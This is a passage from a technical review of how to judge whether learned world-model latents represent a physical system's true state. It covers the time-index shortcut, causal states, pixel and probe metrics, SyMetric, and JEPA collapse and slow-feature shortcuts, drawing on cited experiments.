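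The result changes if the encoder receives only a short window of recent frames. With a three-frame window, an encoder could output the position and velocity at the start of the window and the time elapsed since then. For recording A, the first window gives (1, 0, 0.25), from which the latent dynamics predicts (1, 0, 0.375). The next window instead gives (0.992, −0.125, 0.25), so equivariance fails. No encoder limited to this window could give the same state different latents, because the spring's current state determines its recent frames as well as its future ones. Equal states therefore produce equal windows and equal latents.

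LeWorldModel and TD-MPC2 (an agent that learns its latents partly by predicting rewards) use such windows when they learn from pixels, receiving three frames at a time. Dreamer, the paper's third model family, is the only one with a recurrent memory that could keep a count throughout an episode.

All of the paper's environments also involve actions, which rule out a latent that holds only the starting state and a step count. However, a latent that holds the current state plus a useless step counter still meets both conditions. So does one that holds the starting state and a list of every action so far, although the list would soon outgrow any latent of fixed size. This does not weaken the paper's main finding that trained models are unfaithful, because a definition that is too lenient cannot make a good model fail.

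The obvious repair is to also require the converse of sufficiency, that equal states have equal latents after the opening steps. States and latents then correspond one to one, so a faithful latent is exactly an invertible relabelling of the state. The time-index solution fails this requirement because it gives equal states different codes, as the table shows.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) tests a similar requirement for systems with a finite number of states, such as board games. A model should allow the same continuations after any two sequences that lead to the same state (compression), and different continuations after sequences that lead to different states (distinction). Both tests use only the model's outputs. A time-index model with a perfect decoder would therefore pass the compression test, because all of its codes for a state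 lead to the same future frames. The requirement has to apply to the latents themselves to rule out such a model.

### The smallest code that predicts the future

Another approach measures how much information a latent stores about the past. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, group two histories together whenever they give the same probabilities for every possible future. They call each group a causal state. The causal state predicts the future as well as the entire history does, and they prove that no equally accurate set of states needs less memory. Memory here means the entropy of the states, which is roughly the number of bits needed to record which state the process is in.

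The futures have to be long enough to tell states apart. Vafa and colleagues give the example of Connect-4 with 1,000 rows, played until the board is full. A column stays legal until it holds 1,000 discs, so a model that ignores the board and picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states. Almost every pair of boards has the same legal next moves, and the differences appear only when a column fills up.

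For the spring, suppose that one oscillation takes exactly 50 steps and that every mass swings equally far. Then there are 50 equally likely causal states, one for each phase, and storing the current one takes log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits. A time-index code for a 60-step recording stores one of 50 starting phases and one of 60 step counts, which takes log₂ 3,000 ≈ 11.6 bits. The extra bits don't improve prediction, because they only split each causal state into 60 codes. Doubling the recording's length would add another bit to the time-index code.

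Minimality therefore excludes the time-index solution, but training doesn't necessarily favour a minimal latent. For example, the KL term in the original HGN does not penalise the time index, however many bits it takes up later in a rollout.

A latent can also hold less than the state. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, point out that a simulator's state is always enough to predict what the simulator shows, so the causal state can be coarser than the simulator's state but never more detailed. When it is coarser, a model can predict perfectly without representing everything in the simulator, which they propose as a definition of a shortcut.

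One of their examples is a simplified version of the board game Othello in which pieces never change colour and every game fills the same checkerboard pattern. Each square determines the colour of its piece, so a model does not need to represent colour separately. The time-index solution makes too many distinctions rather than too few, so it is not a shortcut by this definition. The two failures need different remedies, because more varied data can force a model to make a missing distinction but will not necessarily remove one that does not harm its predictions.

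The causal state also depends on which future inputs are possible. Brodjian and colleagues assign two histories to the same causal state only if they predict the same future under every possible input, such as an action or a new camera position. Consider one mass on a spring with k = m = 1 and another with k = m = 2. Their accelerations depend only on k/m, so if they look alike and start alike, their videos are identical, and a model that only predicts the video doesn't need to distinguish them. If someone may push the masses, the same force will accelerate the heavier one half as much, so the model's latent must retain any evidence of the mass from the history. Adding possible inputs brings the causal state closer to the full physical state.

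### Sufficient for which task?

An agent may not need the full state. If its only task is to report how far the mass swings, it needs the energy but not the phase. A latent that encodes only the energy would be unfaithful by Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's definition, which ignores the task so that one model can serve many tasks. Zhu instead defines a latent as control-sufficient if an agent that uses it can do as well as the best agent with access to the full history.

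*Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) applies a similar idea to individual state variables. A set of variables is sufficient for a task if, given the action, the reward depends on the state only through those variables and the variables one step earlier that influence them. The set is minimal if removing any variable makes it insufficient. This minimality is weaker than Shalizi and Crutchfield's, because a code can be wasteful as a whole even when every entry is necessary. For example, if the reward depends on the mass's position, the entries of the time-index latent form a minimal set, since computing the position requires all of q₀, v₀ and t.

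Kim (2026) argues in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* that a latent is good if it keeps what its purpose requires, and that keeping more information does not make it better. Kim distinguishes sufficiency for predicting observations, for control and for predicting the effects of actions. The pair of springs shows why these differ. Suppose a label in the first frame gives the mass and then disappears. A model that only has to predict later frames can discard this information, but an agent rewarded for choosing the heavier mass must keep it, as must a model that has to predict the effect of a push.

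Kim notes that a latent is sufficient for both prediction and control if it is an exact belief state (the probability of each possible state given the history) and the rules of the environment are known. A belief state is also a better standard than the state itself when the observations leave the state uncertain. For example, after a single frame of the spring at its midpoint, the right belief might assign equal probability to the mass moving left or right.

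The time-index latent is control-sufficient for every task on the undisturbed spring, because an agent can compute the current state from it. It can also represent the motion after a push. If a push changes the momentum by Δ at time t, subtracting Δ sin t from q₀ and adding Δ cos t to v₀ gives the starting values that would have led to the new motion. But the latent dynamics then has to compute sines and cosines of the count, rather than only increment it.

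Control sufficiency concerns the best any agent could do with a latent, but real planners are often much simpler. Zhu describes planners that encode a goal and choose the actions whose predicted final latent is closest to it. Suppose the goal is the state (0.878, −0.479), encoded from a clip that begins there as (0.878, −0.479, 0). In recording A, the mass reaches this state at t = 0.5, when its latent is (1, 0, 0.5), which is 0.70 from the goal's latent. But the distance is 0.49 at t = 0 and grows with every step, so a planner that used it to choose when to catch the mass would pick the start of the recording.

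## What pixel error, decoding and symplecticity tests can detect

A standard for latents is useful only if researchers can check whether a trained model meets it. Most published checks compare frames, some decode known quantities from the latent, and a few test whether the latent is a proper phase space.

### Pixel error

Reconstruction error depends on how bright the frames are, so scores from different datasets are hard to compare. The normalised form divides the squared error by the squared brightness of the true frame:

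normalised error = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² / Σᵢ xᵢ²

A perfect frame scores 0 and an entirely black frame scores 1. Botev and colleagues point out that on the spring videos, a model that always outputs a black image can have a lower error than a model with the correct dynamics and the wrong starting phase. If the second model's predicted circle doesn't overlap the true one, the error counts both the missing circle and the misplaced one, so on a black background the model scores about 2.

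A static background causes the opposite problem. Suppose a frame of 32 by 32 pixels has a grey background of brightness 0.5 and a white circle that covers 20 pixels. A model that draws only the background is wrong by 0.5 on 20 pixels, which gives a squared error of 5. The squared brightness of the whole frame is 20 + 1,004 × 0.25 = 271. The normalised error is therefore 5 / 271 = 0.018, although the model omits the only moving object. On a black background, the same omission would give a normalised error of 1.

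Laird and Clark saw a milder version of this with their damped spring. As the rollouts drifted out of phase at large time steps, all four image measures got worse, but average absolute pixel error and structural similarity (a measure of local patterns of brightness and contrast) changed the least. They attribute these smaller changes to the large static background.

### Errors beyond the training length

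Extrapolation error applies the same formula to frames after the end of the training rollouts. This makes it harder for a decoder to succeed by memorising training frames. But extrapolation error is a poor measure of how close a model is to being correct. If the learned spring oscillates 1% too fast, the motion is a tenth of a cycle ahead after ten oscillations and half a cycle ahead after fifty. By then the circle is often on the wrong side, and the model's error can be higher than if it had predicted a black frame.

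VPT avoids some of this by measuring how long a rollout stays accurate instead of how wrong it eventually gets. Botev and colleagues set the error threshold at 0.025 and averaged over 20 trajectories. They divided the result by the trajectory length, so a score of 1 means the rollout never crossed the threshold. They acknowledge that VPT is imperfect because it still compares images. In the grey-background example, a model that never draws the circle would have a perfect VPT because its error stays below 0.025.

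Results from Botev and colleagues give some reason to doubt that a model with a VPT close to 1 has recovered the true dynamics, although they consider it likely. One of their models was a neural ODE, in which a network outputs the latent's rate of change directly, without a Hamiltonian. When they trained it only forward in time, it scored 1.00 running forward on both the spring and two orbiting bodies, but 0.00 running backward on both. The true dynamics are as easy to run backward as forward, so this model had learned something else, at least for some of its latent values. Its dynamics may pull nearby latents together, which would shrink small errors going forward and magnify them going backward.

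Training the neural ODE in both directions raised its backward scores to 0.91 and 0.94 and left the forward scores almost unchanged. This version did best overall, with the top forward score on 11 of the 17 datasets and the top backward score on 13. The Hamiltonian model scored 1.00 in both directions on the spring but 0.29 forward on the two-body system. Models with a physical phase space therefore do not consistently score higher on VPT.

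Running the model backward would not reveal that its latent is just a time index, because the model can decrease the index as easily as increase it. Only the decoder limits how far such a model can run in either direction.

### What a probe can compute for itself

With the true states available, researchers can look past the frames and probe the latent. A probe's score is usually

R² = 1 − Σ(s − ŝ)² / Σ(s − s̄)²

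where s is the true quantity, ŝ is the probe's prediction and s̄ is the average of s. A score of 1 is perfect, and always guessing the average scores 0.

For the time-index latent (q₀, v₀, t), the current state of the spring is

q = q₀ cos t + v₀ sin t  and  p = −q₀ sin t + v₀ cos t

A nonlinear probe with enough capacity can learn these two formulas from examples and will then score R² = 1 for both position and momentum. The probe has solved the equations of motion, which the latent dynamics were supposed to do. Its score confirms only that the latent contains enough information to compute the state.

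A linear probe can't do this because it must use one fixed weight for q₀ and one for v₀ at every time step. If starting states are spread evenly around the ring, as in the spring dataset, the best weights for predicting position are the averages of cos t and sin t over the rollout. The oscillation nearly cancels over 60 steps, so these averages are about 0.13 and 0.09. R² is the sum of their squares, about 0.03, and is the same for momentum.

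Linear probes also reject some good latents. The phase and energy of the spring are legitimate coordinates, but momentum is √(2E) times the cosine of the phase, and the cosine has no linear relationship with the phase over a full cycle. The table gives the R² for momentum that three kinds of probe would reach on three latents, with the phase running from 0 to 2π.

| Probe | Position and momentum | Phase and energy | Time-index latent |
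|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map for all time steps | 1 | 0 | about 0.03 |
| A separate linear map for each time step | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A powerful nonlinear network | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The linear probe with separate weights for each time step is the worst choice here because it accepts the time-index latent and rejects phase and energy. At any fixed t, cos t and sin t are two numbers, so a separate map for each step can store them as weights. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that a probe that changes over time may approximate the physics through its own capacity. Their method, PhyIP, freezes the model's weights, uses a single linear map for all time steps, and tests the probe on systems outside the training distribution.

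Experiments outside mechanics show how much of a score can come from a flexible probe itself. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) removes from a model's latents everything that depends linearly on a material's chemical composition, then tries to predict average atomic mass, which depends on composition alone. A linear probe scores about zero, as expected, but boosted decision trees score between 0.68 and 0.95 on the same latents by using nonlinear traces that the removal left behind. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) argues more generally that if a probe can approximate any function, its success may reflect its own power instead of the representation.

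A higher-capacity probe does not always help, though. In *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026), linear probes on a frozen vision model, DINOv3, did much worse on intense cases than on moderate ones. The gap remained with a two-layer network or a small transformer as the probe, which suggests that the latents themselves barely distinguished the intense cases. A strong probe's failure is therefore better evidence about the latents than its success.

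*What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) counts a variable as present only if a frozen, low-capacity probe recovers it above a threshold fixed in advance, relative to baselines such as a model trained on shuffled targets. A score below the threshold shows only that this probe failed, and the latent may still contain information about the variable. Vakalis also notes that a model can encode a variable in its latent and still predict incorrectly how that variable changes over time, so even a trustworthy probe tests only part of a world model.

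Researchers still treat successful decoding as proof that a model has learned the right latent. *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics from high-dimensional observations* (2026) trains probe networks to recover an angle θ and angular velocity ω from a learned latent, and takes their success as confirmation that the latent is correct, whatever coordinates it uses. A latent that encoded the time index instead of the state would also pass this test. To rule that out, the researchers would also have to show that equal states have equal latents.

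### Tests that change the model

Some researchers test a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on the quantity of interest. Unlike probing, fine-tuning changes the latents as well as the readout. Internò and colleagues compared the two approaches on a 109-million-parameter transformer trained to predict planetary orbits. They repeated a 2025 experiment in which other researchers had fine-tuned such a model to output the force on a planet. They tested each readout on 50 sets of orbits outside the training distribution.

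| Readout of the force | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map from the raw inputs | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe, frozen model | 0.91 | 25% |
| Separate linear probe for each time step, frozen model | 0.96 | 12% |
| Nonlinear probe, frozen model | 0.88 | 23% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 0.05 | 82% |

A single linear map could decode force from the frozen model, but anyone who saw only the fully fine-tuned model would conclude that the transformer contained no information about force. The linear map's success is also mild evidence against a time-index latent, because a fixed linear probe would probably have done badly on one.

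Internò and colleagues traced the damage to the fine-tuning data, in which the star's mass was always the same. In the parts of the network that changed most, the best correlation between a neuron and the planet's speed or distance fell by about 0.15, while the best correlation with mass didn't fall. They conclude that fine-tuning had erased time-varying quantities that were not needed to fit the narrow dataset.

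Fine-tuning can also make a bad model look good. On simulations of exploding stars, none of the models predicted the next state well, and the linear probe's estimates of internal energy had an average error of 140%, about the same as a linear map from the raw inputs. Fine-tuning the whole model reduced the error to 18% (with a spread of similar size), evidently because the network learned to estimate internal energy during fine-tuning.

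The paper groups nonlinear probes with fine-tuning as "invasive" methods, but its results support the warning mainly for fine-tuning. On the orbits, the nonlinear probe did about as well as the linear one. On the supernova data, the nonlinear probe's error was 126%, which correctly indicates failure. Fine-tuning doesn't always do much harm either. In a simulation of turbulent gas, full fine-tuning reached a correlation of 0.81, against 0.83 for the linear probe. The dramatic result on orbits is probably due in large part to the narrow data. Fine-tuning can still help show what a model learns readily from new examples, which is different from what its latents contained beforehand.

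### Sym and SyMetric

Higgins and colleagues, who proposed the time-index solution, wanted a test that this solution would fail. Their test also fits a map from the latent to the true state, then checks whether the map is symplectic (also called canonical) as well as accurate.

Suppose the latent has m positions and m momenta, and the real system has n of each. The Jacobian J of the fitted map is the table of derivatives of every true coordinate with respect to every latent number, with 2n rows and 2m columns. The matrix A records which position belongs with which momentum. For a single pair it is

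A = [ 0  1 ; −1  0 ]

where the semicolon separates the rows, and for more pairs each 1 becomes an identity matrix. The map is symplectic if, at every point,

J A Jᵀ = A

with the larger A on the left and the smaller one on the right. The entries of J A Jᵀ are the Poisson brackets of the true coordinates, computed from their derivatives with respect to the latent. For one true position and momentum, the condition therefore says that {q, p} = 1.

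Sym measures how far the fitted map is from meeting this condition. It is the mean squared difference between J A Jᵀ and A, after allowing for a constant scale factor, so zero is a perfect score. A model passes the combined test, SyMetric, if R² is above 0.9 and Sym is below 0.05. The R² threshold is needed because the derivatives of a map mean little if the map itself doesn't fit.

The time-index latent of HGN has positions (Q₁, Q₂, Q₃) = (q₀, v₀, t) and three momenta that are always zero. The perfect map to the true state is

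q = Q₁ cos Q₃ + Q₂ sin Q₃  and  p = −Q₁ sin Q₃ + Q₂ cos Q₃

Differentiating with respect to the three positions gives a block of two rows and three columns:

B = [ cos Q₃  sin Q₃  p ; −sin Q₃  cos Q₃  −q ]

The map doesn't use the momenta, so their three columns are zero and J = [B 0]. Multiplying by A moves the block to the other side, J A = [0 B]. Multiplying by Jᵀ then pairs B with zeros:

J A Jᵀ = B·0 + 0·Bᵀ… = 0

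The product [0 B]Jᵀ is zero because the zeros in [0 B] multiply Bᵀ and B multiplies the zeros in Jᵀ. No scale factor can turn a zero matrix into A. The mean squared difference from A over the four entries is 0.5, ten times the threshold, so the time-index latent fails SyMetric even though its R² is 1. The same argument applies to any map that depends only on positions.

Because the three momenta never change, the data contain no information about how the true state would vary with them. The calculation assumes that the fitted map does not depend on constant inputs, as will be the case for a regression that penalises unnecessary weights.

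### The 2021 study

Higgins and colleagues compared the measures using 119 trained models and 13 datasets. Among the best models, reconstruction error was almost uncorrelated with VPT (0.07), while extrapolation error had a stronger correlation (0.33). They report two figures for each latent measure, 0.59 and 0.41 for R² and 0.37 and 0.45 for Sym.

The correlation for reconstruction error is evidence against judging models by it, but good models all have low reconstruction error, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. The correlations for Sym are harder to interpret because VPT is itself a pixel measure, and Higgins and colleagues argue that a time-index model could score perfectly on it. If so, a good test of the latent should sometimes give different results from VPT, and the correlations can't establish whether Sym or VPT is right.

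Cases where the metrics disagree are more informative. Some models of two orbiting bodies and of a game called matching pennies had high VPT and high R² but failed SyMetric because of their Sym scores. A spring model passed SyMetric despite a lower VPT than other models. A small error in the learned frequency could explain this, since it would make the frames of a long rollout inaccurate, but the latent space would still be a good phase space.

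The matching pennies case may not be a real failure. In this game, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The dataset follows both players as they gradually shift towards whichever side pays better. If x and y are their probabilities of choosing heads and each round pays plus or minus 1, the learning rule that Botev and colleagues give becomes

dx/dt = 2x(1 − x)(2y − 1)  and  dy/dt = −2y(1 − y)(2x − 1)

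These are Hamilton's equations for H = −2x(1 − x)y(1 − y), with x as the position and y as the momentum. But this H is a product, and HGN can only represent an H that is a sum of a position part and a momentum part. The log-odds u = ln(x/(1 − x)) and v = ln(y/(1 − y)) avoid the problem. In these coordinates

du/dt = 2(2y − 1)  and  dv/dt = −2(2x − 1)

The first rate depends only on v and the second only on u, so a Hamiltonian of the required form exists. A model that learned u and v would represent the complete state and obey Hamilton's equations exactly. But the Poisson bracket of x and y, computed from u and v, is x(1 − x)y(1 − y). The bracket is constant along each trajectory but differs between trajectories, so no single scale factor can correct it.

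If the test compares latents with the probabilities x and y, it could reject a correct model, because a canonical transformation must preserve Hamilton's equations for every Hamiltonian, whereas the log-odds preserve them for this game. Nobody seems to have checked whether the failed models had learned something like the log-odds.

Higgins and colleagues also used their measures to choose between architectures and arrived at HGN++, which has a much smaller latent than HGN and trains on rollouts twice as long. The Hamiltonian model in Botev and colleagues' benchmark has a similar design, with a four-layer fully connected network for each half of the energy and an adjustable weight on the KL term. HGN++ stayed stable over much longer rollouts than HGN, but 11 of the 13 datasets remained unsolved by the SyMetric standard.

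### Correct latents that fail and time-index latents that pass

SyMetric requires the true states, which restricts it to simulations and carefully instrumented experiments. It also depends on which map the regression finds. A latent with spare capacity may hold two copies of the spring, so that Q₁ = Q₂ = q and P₁ = P₂ = p. The map that takes q from Q₁ and p from P₁ is symplectic. Taking p from P₂ instead fits the data equally well, but the Poisson bracket is then zero because Q₁ and P₂ belong to different pairs. The regression may find either map, so a failure is weaker evidence than a pass because a model can fail even when a symplectic map exists.

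A pass has its own limits. Time and energy are canonical coordinates for the spring, so a latent that holds them passes, as it should. But a small change to the time-index latent also lets it pass. Keep q₀ and the counter t as positions, store v₀ as the momentum paired with q₀, and let H be the momentum paired with t. The dynamics are as trivial as before: the counter rises and everything else stays constant. Now, however,

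{q, p} = (∂q/∂q₀)(∂p/∂v₀) − (∂q/∂v₀)(∂p/∂q₀) = cos² t + sin² t = 1

The counter adds nothing to the bracket because neither q nor p depends on the counter's conjugate momentum. Sym is therefore 0, R² is 1, and the model passes SyMetric. HGN can't use this arrangement because its decoder reads only positions, which is part of why the test detects the time-index solution in HGN. SyMetric alone would not be enough to detect that solution in a Hamiltonian model whose decoder reads the whole latent.

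*Hamilton-Jacobi Networks* (Saltzis and Tefas, 2026) uses constants and a clock on purpose. Its encoder takes a state and its time, and is trained to output numbers that stay constant along the trajectory. The decoder takes these constants and any requested time, and returns the state at that time. The inputs are positions and momenta, not video. At every fixed time, the encoder's Jacobian M satisfies MᵀΩM = Ω by construction, where Ω is the paper's name for A. For square matrices, this is equivalent to the condition behind Sym.

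Saltzis and Tefas prove that the prediction loss on the training data is zero exactly when the latents are constant along each training segment. They tested the idea on a spring, a pendulum and the Hénon–Heiles system, whose motion can be chaotic. On most unseen trajectories at the training energies, the latents varied by less than the noise added to each observation in training. Polynomials of degree four or less recovered the energy from the latents with R² above 0.94.

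These latents never change as the system moves, so they do not represent the current state by the standard of invertible relabelling. The ideal version of this model would pass SyMetric if the test treated the clock as part of the latent, but would fail on R² if it did not. The symplectic condition can show that a latent respects the geometry of phase space, but a separate check is needed to show that equal states have equal latents.

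### Symplecticity after 2021

Later models more often build symplecticity in than test for it. *LeHami* (Yalovetzky, Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) replaces the predictor of a JEPA with leapfrog steps of a learned Hamiltonian. Each step is exactly symplectic for any weights, so it preserves volume in the latent space and can't merge two different latents. This is a property of the map from one latent to the next, whereas Sym concerns the map from the latent to the true state. Yalovetzky and colleagues note that nothing in the training ties the latent or its Hamiltonian to the physical ones. The time-index solution's steps are also exactly symplectic, so having such steps doesn't guarantee a symplectic map to the true state.

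*LLN* (2026) draws a similar distinction for a network with symplectic layers. The layers act on an enlarged latent, but the maps into and out of it are not symplectic, so the complete model can represent non-Hamiltonian motion.

Yalovetzky and colleagues cite SyMetric but evaluate their model with frozen probes and with measures of how much rollouts contract. The symplectic step helped on the spring, where the position error after 50 steps was 0.074, against 0.223 for a plain network and 0.164 for a transformer given the same encoder and latent. It did worse on the two orbiting bodies, with an error of 0.421 after 70 steps, against 0.148 for the plain network and 0.183 for the transformer. The rollouts drifted along the orbit because the learned energy didn't match the physical energy, so a step can apparently be exactly symplectic and still follow the wrong Hamiltonian.

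No later study appears to have adopted SyMetric as its main score. *Discovering Phase Space Structure in Learned Hamiltonian Systems* (2025) measures energy drift, the effective number of latent dimensions, and how closely generated trajectories match the true distribution over phase space. These measures suit a chaotic double pendulum because no model can match its individual frames for long. *SJEPA* (2026) fits an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) from latents to true states on the training data, then measures rollout error in physical units. The time-index latent would do badly on this test, but so would latents that encode phase and energy.

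*world2vec* (2026) checks whether independently trained encoders learn the same latents up to an affine map. This test does not require true states. Agreement between runs would not rule out a shortcut, though, because two models that both stored q₀, v₀ and t would agree perfectly. The paper also reports latent rollout consistency but warns that a trivial embedding can score highly on it.

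## Latents that collapse, omit objects or copy the next frame

Nobody appears to have found the time-index solution in a trained model, but researchers have found models whose latents omit part of the state, and others whose latents contain parts of the frame the model should be predicting.

### Why a constant latent minimises the prediction loss

A JEPA's encoder produces its own prediction targets, so if it maps every input to the same latent, the prediction loss can fall to zero. Zero is the lowest possible squared error, which makes complete collapse a global minimum. Training can also drift towards collapse gradually. If the encoder shrinks every latent to a tenth of its size and the predictor shrinks its outputs to match, the loss falls to a hundredth of its old value, although the predictions are no better. Udrescu and Tegmark saw similar shrinkage in their video model.

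Zhao, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning*, measured collapse in a model that predicts future latents and robot actions together. They used the effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the latents vary. It was 1.03 without any safeguard and 76.8 with a common one, in which a slowly updated average of the encoder computes the targets. With the safeguard, success on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, rose from 69.95% to 94.05%. On LIBERO-Plus, which alters the lighting, backgrounds, camera positions and other conditions of those tasks, it rose from 2.18% to 30.43%. Because the collapsed model still completed most of the unaltered tasks, success on them is weak evidence that a model's latents haven't collapsed.

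LeWorldModel uses a different safeguard, the Sketched-Isotropic-Gaussian Regularizer (SIGReg). It adds a penalty to the prediction loss unless the latents, taken together, follow a Gaussian distribution with the same variance in every direction. Testing this directly is hard when a latent has 192 dimensions. SIGReg therefore projects the batch of latents Z onto M random directions uₘ and tests each set of projections separately:

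SIGReg(Z) = (1/M) Σₘ T(Zuₘ)

T is the Epps–Pulley statistic, which measures how far a set of scalars is from a Gaussian. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, a distribution whose projections match a Gaussian's in all directions is itself that Gaussian. Maes and colleagues use 1,024 directions and multiply the penalty by 0.1 before adding it to the prediction loss. A constant latent projects to a single point in every direction and incurs a large penalty. Shrinking the latents is also penalized, because it gives them the wrong variance.

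SIGReg controls only how the latents are distributed. It places no requirement on which properties of a frame they represent.

### A ball missing from the latent

In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) trained LeWorldModel on a simple game with two balls. A white ball bounces by itself, and a red ball moves only when an action pushes it. The agent has to bring the red ball to a target without touching the white one, so it needs the positions of both.

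Zhu and colleagues encoded pairs of frames and compared the distance between the two latents with the distance between each ball's two positions. The rank correlation was 0.4006 for the white ball and −0.0008 for the red ball, the only one the agent controls. The latents were well spread out, as SIGReg requires, but their distances were unrelated to the red ball's position. They call such an encoder lazy rather than collapsed.

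A correlation near zero does not by itself prove that the position is missing from the latent. On Reacher, a task with a two-jointed arm, the correlation for LeWorldModel was only 0.010, yet the planner succeeded in 84.8% of trials and a probe recovered the fingertip's position almost exactly. In the two-ball game, though, the probe results match the distance results. A small nonlinear network trained on 50,000 latents located the white ball almost perfectly but did no better on the red ball than guessing its average position.

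As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues attach a small auxiliary network, or head, to the latent during training. Its task is to recover the bounding box of every object that matters for planning, where a box b consists of a centre, a width and a height. The target is not the boxes themselves but a sum over visually identical objects,

y = Σᵢ [cos(Wᵀbᵢ), sin(Wᵀbᵢ)]

where W is a fixed matrix of frequencies. The sum doesn't depend on the order of the objects, so nobody has to decide which of six identical balls is number one. The head's error also trains the encoder and the predictor, and the head is unnecessary once training ends. The table compares the two models in their main evaluation, where the correlations differ slightly from those above.

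| Measure | LeWorldModel | With auxiliary head |
|---|---|---|
| Distance correlation, red ball | −0.010 | 0.431 |
| Distance correlation, white ball | 0.423 | 0.325 |
| Nonlinear probe error, red ball | 1.010 | 0.0004 |
| Nonlinear probe error, white ball | 0.0002 | 0.0004 |
| Planning success, target 4 steps away | 1.1% | 92.4% |
| Planning success, target 8 steps away | 0.0% | 62.1% |

With six white balls, LeWorldModel's latent distances tracked neither colour, and the head raised success at four steps from 1.9% to 67.2%. On four standard tasks where LeWorldModel already did well, the head raised success by only 2 to 5 percentage points.

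The large improvement in the ball game shows that the architecture could represent the red ball, but the prediction loss and SIGReg were not enough to make it do so. The remedy depends on someone listing the objects that matter, however, and the simulator supplied their exact boxes. When Zhu and colleagues added noise to the boxes, success with three white balls fell from 81.2% to 75.9%, still far above LeWorldModel's.

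### The slow-feature shortcut

*MotionJEPA* (Karmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 finding by Sobal and colleagues that JEPAs cope well with visual noise that changes at every step but fail when the noise stays fixed throughout a video, because the encoder represents the fixed pattern and neglects whatever moves.

Zhao and colleagues give a simple derivation of this slow-feature shortcut. Split the latent into a part S that stays the same throughout a trajectory and a part D that changes:

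Zₜ = α_s S + α_d Dₜ

The two coefficients set how much each part contributes. If the predictor merely copies the current latent, S cancels and the expected loss is

E‖Zₜ₊₁ − Zₜ‖² = α_d² E‖Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ‖²

The encoder can bring this to zero by setting α_d = 0, which means it no longer encodes anything that moves. A Gaussian regulariser doesn't prevent this collapse, because differences in S between trajectories can fully satisfy it. The slowly averaged target encoder doesn't prevent it either, because its targets drift with the encoder.

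The energy of the mass on a spring is such a feature. Suppose an encoder reads a few frames at a time and outputs only the energy, stretched so that its values across all videos form a Gaussian. This latent never changes during a video, so copying the current latent predicts the next one perfectly, and SIGReg adds no penalty. But it contains no information about where the mass is in its swing. The constants are enough here because there is no decoder, whereas the time-index latent also needed a counter because its decoder had to draw each frame.

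A latent that held the spring's full state could also reach zero prediction loss if the predictor learned the motion, but copying is easier to learn. When some of the motion is unpredictable, the shortcut also has the lower loss, because no predictor can remove the full-state latent's error on the unpredictable part.

To look for the shortcut in practice, Zhao and colleagues tracked the share of latent variance that occurs within trajectories instead of between them. It shrank quickly during training, even though the latents as a whole stayed diverse. They tried two changes to the loss:

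- Reweighting splits the prediction error over four future frames into its average and its fluctuations, and gives the fluctuations twice the weight.
- Masking ignores image patches that barely change, which otherwise dominate the average because most of a typical frame is background.

The success rate on LIBERO-Plus rose from 30.43% to 35.50% with reweighting and to 36.90% with both changes. The model had lost only part of the motion before the changes, when a linear probe recovered the velocity of the robot's hand on LIBERO-Plus with R² = 0.76, compared with 0.78 afterward.

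Karmann and colleagues found much more severe information loss. They built three small games with known states and trained each model on 10 million four-frame episodes. They used large nonlinear probes to test whether information was present at all, even if it was hard to read out. An error of 1 means the probe did no better than guessing the average. The table gives the errors for Pong, in which the ball moves fast and the score rarely changes.

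| Encoder | Ball | Bats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, no training | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 |
| Inverse dynamics | 1.001 | 0.002 | 1.002 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

LeWorldModel's latents held only the score. Even a model with random weights preserves most of the information about the ball, so training must have removed it. Karmann and colleagues observed this happening in a side-scrolling game, where the probe's error for the player's dinosaur fell to about 0.1 after 5,000 training steps but was back at 1.0 by step 20,000. The change was not visible in the training loss.

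The inverse-dynamics model has an extra network that must infer the action from two consecutive latents. This forces the encoder to represent what actions affect, which in Pong is the bats, but does not require it to represent anything else.

MotionJEPA uses the change in the image instead. A second encoder turns the difference between consecutive frames, oₜ₊₁ − oₜ, into a code dₜ, and a small network predicts dₜ from the latents zₜ and zₜ₊₁. It can do so only if those latents contain what changed. SIGReg applies to both z and d, since d could otherwise collapse too. The method needs no action labels or object positions. With the same settings for all three games, every probe error on encoded frames was below 0.1, although some reached 0.35 after a five-step rollout.

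Better tuning partly fixes LeWorldModel. Karmann and colleagues tried SIGReg weights up to 100, and the best one cut the average error in Pong from 0.658 to 0.061. But in a golf game with several moving obstacles, the average error stayed at 0.76.

Zhu and colleagues also tested planning on four standard tasks after replacing the plain backgrounds with photographs of wood. Each trial used a different crop of the wood, which had no effect on the task and stayed fixed throughout, making the background an ideal slow feature. On Push-T, in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, LeWorldModel succeeded in 4.0% of trials, compared with the 91.2% they measured with the usual plain background. Averaged over the four tasks, success over 25 steps was 20.4% for LeWorldModel, 77.2% with inverse dynamics, 81.8% for MotionJEPA and 86.4% for the last two combined.

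This explanation fits the two-ball result less well, because LeWorldModel kept the ball that moves all the time. Zhu and colleagues attribute the omission to an encoder that keeps only the information needed to lower the prediction loss, but they don't establish why it keeps the white ball and not the red one.

### Latents with misleading distances

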